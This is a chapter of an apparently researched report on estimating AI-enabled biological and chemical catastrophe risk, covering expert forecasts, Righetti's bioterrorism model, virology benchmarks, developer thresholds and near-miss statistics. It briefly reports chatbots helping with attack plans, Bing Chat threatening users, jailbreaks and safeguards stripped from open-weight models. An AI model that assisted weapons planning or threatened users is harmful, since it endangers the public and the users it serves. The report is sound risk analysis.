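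Models have improved since the trial. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, above the 31% needed to beat the typical expert. But the models of mid-2025 were already beating experts on similar questions when Hong and colleagues found little effect in the laboratory, so higher scores alone are weak evidence that a new trial would have a different result.

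A better reason to expect a change is that newer models may no longer make the mistakes that held participants back. Wrong DNA sequences were a major problem in 2025. In Reflection AI's computer-based test of DNA design, three of the 13 models succeeded in every attempt they completed. If a model identifies the right sequence and materials for a novice, more people might finish that task, which only about one in six managed in the trial. They would still have to grow the cells and produce the virus by hand, and only a new laboratory trial can measure how much a better model helps with that.

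## Modelled biological and chemical catastrophes

Laboratory trials cover only part of the path to an epidemic, and no known epidemic was caused with a language model's help, so estimates of the overall risk depend heavily on expert judgement. In the largest survey on the subject, experts thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold if AI could match top virologists on a written test. AI reached that level in April 2025, but a later survey did not show that increase.

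### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than half reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

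They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that probability.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

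The experts considered the safeguards only in the influenza scenario, so the reduction starts from 1.25% rather than 1.5%. Under these safeguards, developers would have to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The law would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase the experts expected from AI. But developers are not currently required to keep their most advanced models closed, and anyone can download capable open-weight models.

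People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may worry about the subject more than other biologists do. This can't fully explain the results, though, because the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute asked about the risk in 2028 if AI reached this level in early 2026. There would be better models by 2028, and the experts could take those into account, so the 1.5% is also not the effect of a model that only just passes the test.

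### How the assumed death toll changes the result

An epidemic counts only if it kills at least 100,000 people, so the minimum expected deaths are 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 a year with no assumption about AI capability, and 0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500 a year if AI matches the virologists. A model described below assumes 2.5 million deaths, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million.

| Annual probability | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
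|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 | 125,000 |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 | 150,000 |

Expected deaths here depend more on the assumed toll than on the assumed effect of AI. Raising the probability from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies expected deaths by 5, while raising the toll from 100,000 to 2.5 million multiplies them by 25.

Real epidemics would also vary in size. Suppose that 90% of human-caused epidemics killed 100,000 people, 9% killed a million and 1% killed 20 million. The average would be 380,000 deaths, and more than half of that would come from the worst 1%. Two experts who agree on the probability of an epidemic could therefore still disagree greatly about expected deaths if they assume different worst cases.

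### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting test in the survey is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs, some of which require interpreting an image. It focuses on methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but leaves out openly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model has some of the knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but doesn't show that it can guide someone through making a weapon.

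| Model | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28% | TakeoverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | SecureBio |

The earlier scores come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a tracker of dangerous AI capabilities, and the latest from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Scores from different sources may not be fully comparable. For instance, Reflection AI describes a version with 279 questions but used only the 107 that need no images.

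GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 54% was higher than that of every human expert who took the test. Strict scoring can lower results on such tests. In one format that SecureBio uses, a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct answers. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time would get only 59% of such questions right (0.9^5).

Scores rose by 16 points between GPT-4.5 and o3, which came out two months apart, and by about 10 points in the 14 months after that. Since the best models now outscore all the experts, further gains on this test are weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

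### What forecasters said after AI passed the test

Most experts in the survey had not expected AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but o3 already matched them when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the annual risk was then rising toward 1.5%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey by the same institute. It covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and began after August 2025, when o3 had been available for months. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. This survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have made the estimate higher than in the earlier survey.

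The two groups contained different people, and some in the later group may not have known about o3's result. The experts in the earlier survey may also have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be a great help in a laboratory, which requires a different ability.

The later survey supports this explanation. Its participants tried to predict the results of the novice trial described in the previous chapter, and most expected language models to help far more than they did. Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

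Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass the written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Both mistakes are reasons to treat the 1.5% figure with caution, because it depends on a link between test scores and real ability that has so far been weaker than experts assumed.

The estimates behind the median also varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If an event killed 100,000 people, that range would mean 5 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The range was much narrower in the second round, but by then the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group.

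Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would change the forecasts. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. But the forecasters' median prediction was that only 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

This survey counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", which makes the effect of AI on attacks harder to see. If accidents made up half of a 0.3% risk and AI had no effect on them, a rise in the total to 1.5% would mean that the risk from attacks had risen ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%.

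### From intent to epidemic

Surveys like these give a single number for a long chain of events. Someone has to want to cause an epidemic, choose a pathogen, obtain materials, make the pathogen in a laboratory and release it, all without getting caught, and the disease then has to spread.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimates the parts of this chain separately in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). His model covers "lone wolves", groups of one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

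Righetti thinks AI could help people identify a suitable pathogen, plan an attack without being detected, or learn the necessary laboratory skills. Many of the experts he interviewed thought no single obstacle stops every attacker, so help with several of these tasks could multiply the risk.

In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps produce attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, assuming no safeguards.

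| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training (150,000) who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates (20 million) who could | 1% | 11% |
| Others (200 million) who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Capable PhDs who would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Capable graduates who would try | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Capable others who would try | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
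| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The model also includes a chance that the authorities stop the attacker, and this chance is the same in both columns. The expected deaths are the midpoints of simulated distributions, so they don't equal the product of the central estimates. The distributions are very wide. With AI, the 90% range is from about 1,000 to 305,000 deaths a year.

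The model implies that a capable attacker would release a virus less than once a century without AI (0.15% ÷ 20% = 0.75% a year) and about once every 20 years with it. Most of the increase comes from graduates. The number who could make a virus rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million, while the number of capable PhDs only doubles, from 30,000 to 60,000.

Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of capable graduates and others who try. This is plausible because people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do, but a laboratory trial can't test it. Without this assumption, the risk with AI would be a little over half as high.

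The other condition, that an extra 10% of graduates could make a virus, is easier to test. The 2025 trial found no gain on its core tasks, and a gain of 10 percentage points was at the very top of the plausible range. Those tasks were also easier than making influenza virus. Mid-2025 models had therefore probably not reached the level in Righetti's scenario.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, Righetti's own estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. He leaves out states and large terrorist groups, so the total biological risk from such AI could be higher.

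Righetti's results are close to those of the Forecasting Research Institute. Both have a baseline in the tenths of a percent and a fivefold to sevenfold increase from AI. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the institute helped run Righetti's survey of reviewers and both projects rely on the judgement of people who know the same small literature.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

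Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had far more resources than the lone attackers in Righetti's model. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. In the early 1990s it tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax against people in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, it killed nobody with either, and its anthrax came from a harmless strain.

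The group did kill people with sarin, a nerve agent. Its 1994 attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight. In March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and sending thousands to hospital. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

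Aum had money, premises and university-educated members but failed with biological weapons, while Ivins, if the FBI is right, succeeded with the expertise and access his job gave him. This suggests that specialist skill is a bigger obstacle than money. People who worry about AI can argue that a good enough model could supply that skill. Sceptics can reply that Aum's members could also read the scientific literature but lacked experience, which reading does not provide. Both arguments fit the two cases, because nobody knows whether expert advice would have made Aum's programme succeed.

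We can't learn much about epidemics from either case, because anthrax rarely if ever spreads from person to person and botulinum toxin never does. The closest precedent may be the 1977 "Russian flu", which Righetti lists as a potential accidental release. No lone attacker is known to have started an epidemic in modern times, so the 20% chance that an attack starts one has no direct historical basis.

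### Why chemical attacks have a lower ceiling

A chemical agent harms the people it reaches and then disperses or breaks down, so killing ten times as many people generally takes much more of it or a more crowded place. A contagious virus makes copies of itself, so a few infections can in principle become millions. This is why forecasts of 100,000 deaths from one attack concern biological attacks.

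Even states with chemical arsenals have killed far fewer people than that in a single attack. Iraq's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, one of the worst, killed up to about 5,000 people. Aum had its own sarin laboratory, and its deadliest attack killed 13 people at the time.

The chemical record is also much longer. It includes the gas attacks of the First World War, later attacks by governments and hundreds of terrorist plots. About 3% of the plots in the historical database that Amazon used for its thresholds caused at least 100 casualties. Modellers can start from that rate and estimate how AI might change it. For an engineered epidemic, they have to guess the baseline too.

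Chemical attacks can still count as catastrophes in law. The Tokyo attack would probably have met California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, although it killed fewer than 50 people. The anthrax letters would not have met it even if all 22 victims counted. Policymakers concerned with the next attack of this size might therefore focus more on chemistry, while those concerned with expected deaths would focus more on biology. For example, a 5% annual chance of a chemical attack that kills 100 people would add 5 expected deaths a year, while a 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 would add 300.

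### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduced in 2023 and has revised several times since. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. This assumes that many such people fail because they lack knowledge or guidance that a model could give them.

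Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, in May 2026. ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on ConductAtlas's description the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientists.

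OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is the High level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Most trials instead compare against a control group that can use today's internet. A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one without human help.

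| Threshold | Models | Developer's judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier threshold for weapons (ASL-3) | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule it out | Precaution |
| CB-1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely reached | Finding, with some doubt |
| CB-1 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reached | Finding |
| CB-2 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not reached, but protections added | Precaution |
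| OpenAI's High | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Precaution |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. The model's *System card* (2025) covered trials with volunteers, tests by experts and questions about virology. OpenAI took the same approach two months later, when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

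Anthropic's judgement that newer models have reached CB-1 is a stronger claim, but it is still about what models can do in tests, not what anyone has done with them. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. The CB-1 threshold is about people with basic training, who may not be able to use that information, so this is only indirect evidence that the model has reached it.

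The judgement that the model had not crossed CB-2 is harder to interpret. Gentic.news argues that the available tests measure the ability poorly, which makes this verdict the likelier one whether or not it is correct. It proposes intermediate warning levels to prompt caution earlier. The criticism of the tests is fair, since nobody can safely test whether a model helps to create a new weapon. But Anthropic added protections against this danger anyway, so the verdict affected the release less than it might seem.

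SecureBio's experts switched off OpenAI's biological content filters and found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human input because of its limited judgement. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refused more than 90%.

### The argument from hands-on skill

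Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the best-known critique of these concerns, and concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". Several of them, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which sells language models and could benefit from lighter regulation, but others came from universities and a research institute.

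Critics mainly object that early studies measured only access to information, which is one of the steps needed to cause harm. In a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, small groups of students used chatbots to find out how someone might start a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. The later RAND and OpenAI studies included such a group and found no significant benefit from AI.

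Peppin and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they say that every comparison of AI with the internet found a non-significant effect. They list an Anthropic trial of Claude 3 that reported "minor uplift", and they say its statistical significance is unclear. Small trials can also miss a real effect, as the previous chapter showed.

Their stronger argument concerns tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. An attacker needs materials, a laboratory and experience of the work, and a chatbot supplies none of these directly. Scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme described how hard it was to produce a new strain of bacteria, even with state backing. OpenAI said in 2024 that its o1 models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

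The evidence since then supports both sides. The Virology Capabilities Test was an attempt to measure some of this practical knowledge, and models now outscore experts on it. But written answers don't give anyone hands-on skill, and the 2025 novice trial found no clear increase in completed work. For novices using the models of that time, Peppin and colleagues were more accurate than most of the forecasters. The need for hands-on skill may still not keep the risk low, because AI can raise the overall chance of success without removing every obstacle.

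Much of the disagreement is about how many people could already do the work. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's baseline also includes 30,000 capable PhDs (20% of 150,000), but it adds 200,000 graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory without AI. If most of those graduates could not do it, his baseline is too high. The effect of AI could then be smaller than he thinks if they lack laboratory experience, or larger if they lack only good instructions.

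Peppin and colleagues recommend studying the whole chain and concentrating on AI built for biology, such as models that predict protein structure, rather than on all general-purpose models. They found that these specialised tools were often unreliable and took expertise to use, and they knew of no case of anyone misusing one to cause harm. General-purpose models have since become able to operate such tools. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed other models on every part of a protein-design task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning. Regulating specialised tools separately makes less sense if a general-purpose model can run them for someone who couldn't do so alone.

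## What a record of smaller harms can show about a rare catastrophe

In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote a letter objecting to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. They argued in part that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped anyone create weapons. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the letter as an example of a wider call for policymakers to wait for evidence.

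The letter was right about the record, and no mass-casualty chemical or biological attack carried out with an AI model's help has come to light since. How reassuring that is depends on how often we would expect such an attack. If we would expect one less than once in a lifetime, a few years without one are almost no evidence either way.

### Four quiet years

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the two forecasts from the previous chapter, an annual risk of a human-caused epidemic of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists. Suppose that one of these two rates has applied since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chance of four years without an epidemic is then:

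- 0.997^4, or about 98.8%, if the rate is 0.3%
- 0.985^4, or about 94.1%, if the rate is 1.5%

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, is 98.8 ÷ 94.1, or about 1.05. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 51%.

A likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the lower annual rate (0.3% rather than 1.5%) would raise a person's confidence in that rate from 50% to 91%. Each year without an epidemic multiplies the ratio by 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012, so reaching 10 would take about 190 such years. A single epidemic would favour the higher rate by a factor of 5 (1.5 ÷ 0.3), cancelling out about 133 years without one.

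Even a ratio of 1.05 is too high, because the forecasts were for 2028, not the years since 2022, and AI did not match the virologists until April 2025. Counting only the 19 months since then gives a ratio of about 1.02.

The *rule of three* sets an upper limit on a risk when nothing has happened yet. After *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. The rule is accurate only for more than about 30 trials, so four years without a catastrophe require the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), which gives an annual limit of about 53%. Nobody has suggested a risk above that. Lowering the limit to 1.5% would take about 200 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.3% would take about 1,000.

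Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. After *s* events in *n* years, the estimated chance of an event next year is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With no events in four years, that is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. This is far above any serious forecast, because the rule starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and four years of data are too few to correct that assumption.

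The same arithmetic works well for common events. The baseline model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms implies 128 successful attacks a year, so one year with none would be enough to reject the model.

### When a few losses dominate the total

Large cyberattacks raise a similar problem, even though there are many more incidents. The public ledger of AI-assisted cyberattacks had 289 entries in November 2026. Suppose that one attack in 10,000 costs over $10 billion. (This figure and the others in this example are invented.) The chance that 289 attacks include no such loss is 0.9999^289, or about 97%. If losses that large were impossible, the chance would be 100%, so the absence of one does little to show which case is true.

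By the rule of three, 289 attacks without such a loss rule out only a rate above about 1 in 100. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 attacks without one, which would take 150 years at the 2026 rate of roughly 200 reports a year.

The average loss is also misleading. In the invented distribution below, each size of attack causes ten times the loss of the next smaller size and is about a tenth as common.

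| Loss per attack | Share of attacks | Expected number in 289 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 90% | 260 | $1.8 million |
| $20 million | 9% | 26 | $1.8 million |
| $200 million | 0.9% | 2.6 | $1.8 million |
| $2 billion | 0.09% | 0.26 | $1.8 million |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.03 | $2 million |

The true average is $9.2 million per attack, and the two largest sizes account for about 40% of it. But there is a 75% chance (0.999^289) that a ledger of 289 attacks contains neither, in which case its average would typically be about $5.4 million. If the ledger included one $20 billion attack, its average would be about $75 million, eight times the true figure. The errors would cancel out over a great many ledgers, but we have only one, and most ledgers would give a figure that is too low.

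Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed. A modeller who assumes a thinner tail can miss the problem entirely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard insurance model in which events occur at random at a steady rate and each causes a random loss. In its simplest version, the losses follow an exponential curve, which falls off very quickly. With an average loss of $9.2 million, a $10 billion loss would be practically impossible, so the paper goes on to a more general model.

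They call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think it is especially serious for AI, because analysts may not have imagined some of the events that matter. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would work independently, so that the people who write a scenario don't also decide how likely it is.

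The US terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, but not how likely such an attack was. Insurers know what buildings are worth and which ones they insure, but nobody has comparable data on the likelihood of the attack. Underwriters pricing cover for an AI-assisted epidemic would also lack data on its likelihood.

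### Changing models, safeguards and hidden cases

The calculations above treat every year as a repeat of the same experiment, but models change substantially in much less than a year. In September 2026, Google reported that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines, but ten weeks later it described something close to one. A model can also become more dangerous after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can retrain a downloadable model in ways that weaken its safeguards, so comparing it with existing tools at release doesn't show how much harm it could do later.

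Some parts of the risk change slowly, though. A language model doesn't alter how hard it is to keep cells alive by hand, and people's reasons for wanting to commit mass murder probably haven't changed much since 2022. A modeller can estimate those parts from decades of older cases and remeasure only AI's effect with each generation of models. Remeasuring requires new trials, and a trial like the one with 153 novices takes months to run and more to publish, by which time a better model may exist.

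Safeguards make a record with no attacks hard to interpret. If companies block dangerous requests and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or an attack might not have happened anyway. Waiting won't show which explanation is right. The experts in the forecasting survey thought safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in one scenario, and it would take more than 200 years without an attack for the record to favour the lower rate by a factor of 10.

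There is a good argument that obstacles other than safeguards, such as the need for laboratory skill or a lack of people who want to try, explain much of the absence of attacks. All four chatbots in the GAO's covert test helped with attack plans, and people can download models and strip out their safeguards. If refusals were the only obstacle, somebody who got past them should have managed an attack by now. The argument is weaker for the newest models, because developers restrict their most dangerous abilities more tightly and few people have had a chance to misuse these models.

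Experiments can separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of the model. Hong and colleagues' trial left out safety classifiers, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without its filters. Such results are more informative about safeguards than another year without an attack.

The record can also exaggerate the effect of AI, because AI's presence in an attack does not show that the attack depended on it. Individual case files rarely settle this, but researchers may still be able to measure the overall effect. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, even though they could not say which smokers would have stayed healthy if they had not smoked. If nearly every attacker now uses AI, as Google's John Hultquist assumes, researchers have few non-users to compare them with and must rely on comparisons with earlier years.

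Secrecy and delay hide other cases. The operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 dated back to the previous December. Governments can keep secrets for much longer. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

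A catastrophe would be hard to hide. Even the Sverdlovsk outbreak became known abroad within months, although its cause was kept secret. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would certainly become public, but a language model's part in it might not. Secrecy would therefore mainly hide failed attempts and the role of AI. If nine in ten attempts stay secret, a count of known attempts is too low by a factor of ten. That error is large, but much smaller than the factor of 200 spanned by the middle half of the experts' forecasts of an outbreak.

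The small harms may also have different causes from the large ones. Deepfake fraud, for example, has little in common with growing a virus. Motives differ too, since an extortionist wants the victim to stay in business and pay, whereas the people behind NotPetya wanted to destroy data. Some steps are still common to both, such as breaking into a shared supplier, and the record is most useful where small and large harms overlap in this way.

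### When a near miss is informative

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to estimate the risk by counting them, so they study events that could have led to one. For each event at an American reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the probability that it would have damaged the core, given the safety equipment that was still working. If a country had ten events in a year and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the estimated risk of an accident that year would be about 1%, even though none had occurred.

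The method works because engineers know how a reactor can fail and how reliable its parts are. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. In March 1979, much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island with the reactor at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted. A near miss like the one at Davis-Besse is informative because it differs from a serious accident mainly in luck.

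A near miss helps prevent accidents elsewhere only if people there hear about it. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided a mountain on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and the airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses across the industry. For comparison, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the cases on Manifold Security's list of accidental harm by AI agents.

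A simple count of failed plots adds little to an estimate of the annual risk of mass casualties. MP-IDSA counts about 40 ricin plots and incidents in the 48 years from 1978 to 2025, with no mass casualties. By the rule of three, the chance that a plot causes mass casualties is below about 3/40, or 7.5%. At 40/48 plots a year, the annual risk is below 3/40 × 40/48 = 3/48, or about 6%. The number of plots cancels out, so applying the rule directly to 48 years without mass casualties gives the same limit.

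The plots become useful once we know how far each one got. In the earlier example, an attack has four steps, each with a 30% chance of success. Of 40 plots, 12 would get past the first step, about 4 past the second and 1 past the third, and probably none would succeed. If AI raised the chance at the first step to 60%, 24 plots would get past it instead of 12. Investigators could notice that change long before an attack succeeded, but they would have to record where each plot failed. This can be difficult. In the Gujarat case, accounts still differ on whether the suspect had any ricin.

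Counting late-stage attempts also shortens the wait for evidence. Righetti's model puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it. Favouring the lower figure by a factor of 10 would take about 270 years without an epidemic. The model also implies that somebody would release a virus, successfully or not, in 0.75% of years without AI and 5% of years with it. Distinguishing those two rates would take about 53 years. That is still too long to inform decisions about today's models, so researchers need to look at even earlier steps, such as what novices can do in a laboratory.

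People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. As Casper and colleagues recall, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes only rule out a failure rate above about 28%. Engineers had better evidence than the number of flights, because they had found damage to the boosters' rubber seals after earlier launches. But managers saw that those flights had survived and took it as a sign that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. A plot that fails because the plotter made one mistake can mislead people in the same way.

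### Scenarios that nothing could refute

People who worry about catastrophes can make the opposite mistake. If there has been no attack, they can say the safeguards worked. If novices gain little from AI in a trial, they can say newer models are better. If a plot fails, they can say the next plotter may be more competent. Each answer may be true, but someone who has one for every result is no longer learning from the evidence.

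Under probability theory, if one result would raise an estimate, the opposite result must lower it, so leaving the estimate unchanged would be an error. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.2%, sees a 10% chance that the next laboratory trial will find a large effect, and would raise the estimate to 0.7% if it does. If the trial finds no such effect, the forecaster must lower the estimate to about 0.14%, because 0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.14% ≈ 0.2%.

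Many forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey revised their estimates after the novice trial, so the scenario can be treated as a testable claim. However, the tests concern the steps towards an epidemic rather than the epidemic itself.

Nobody can check the final estimates in the same way. If one expert says 0.3% and another says 1.5%, it will take about 190 years to find out who was closer. Superforecasters built their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a few years, and that skill may not carry over to rare epidemics. Both experts and superforecasters did badly on the intermediate questions that have resolved, as the previous chapter showed.

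Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one even though each extra detail makes it less likely. If a story has five details, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3%. Carpenter and colleagues still want scenarios to include many causes and possible countermeasures, so that an underwriter can examine each link and assign a low probability to an implausible one. This could restrain alarm as well as complacency, provided underwriters are willing to assign a low probability to a frightening story.

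Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger of their models. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and stands to gain if the government responds by restricting open-weight competitors. When the company wants to release the model, it benefits from reassuring people about the risk. Rating a model as dangerous "as a precaution" can serve both purposes, because the rating draws attention to the model's abilities and the safeguards justify the release.

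Casper and colleagues worry mostly that a sparse record of harm could be falsely reassuring. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason to write little down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns firms against recording dangers in documents that could later appear in court.

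### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute over policy is about *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
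3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They used these steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study can still be right, but isn't enough by itself to show that open models have made society less safe.

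Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. People had long been able to fake such images with editing software, but open models made it easy for someone without skill to target a particular person, and there was no good defence. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same ones, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this.

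The conclusion about software flaws has held up less well than the one about images. By late 2026, attackers were using language models, though not always open ones, to find flaws and write attacks that exploit them. The sixth step helps here because Kapoor and colleagues stated that their conclusion assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders, so readers can see which assumption to re-examine.

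The result also depends on the baseline. If each new model adds 10% to a risk and developers compare it only with the previous one, every release looks harmless, but ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6 (1.1^10). California's SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding only information that the public can get from a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI avoids it by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

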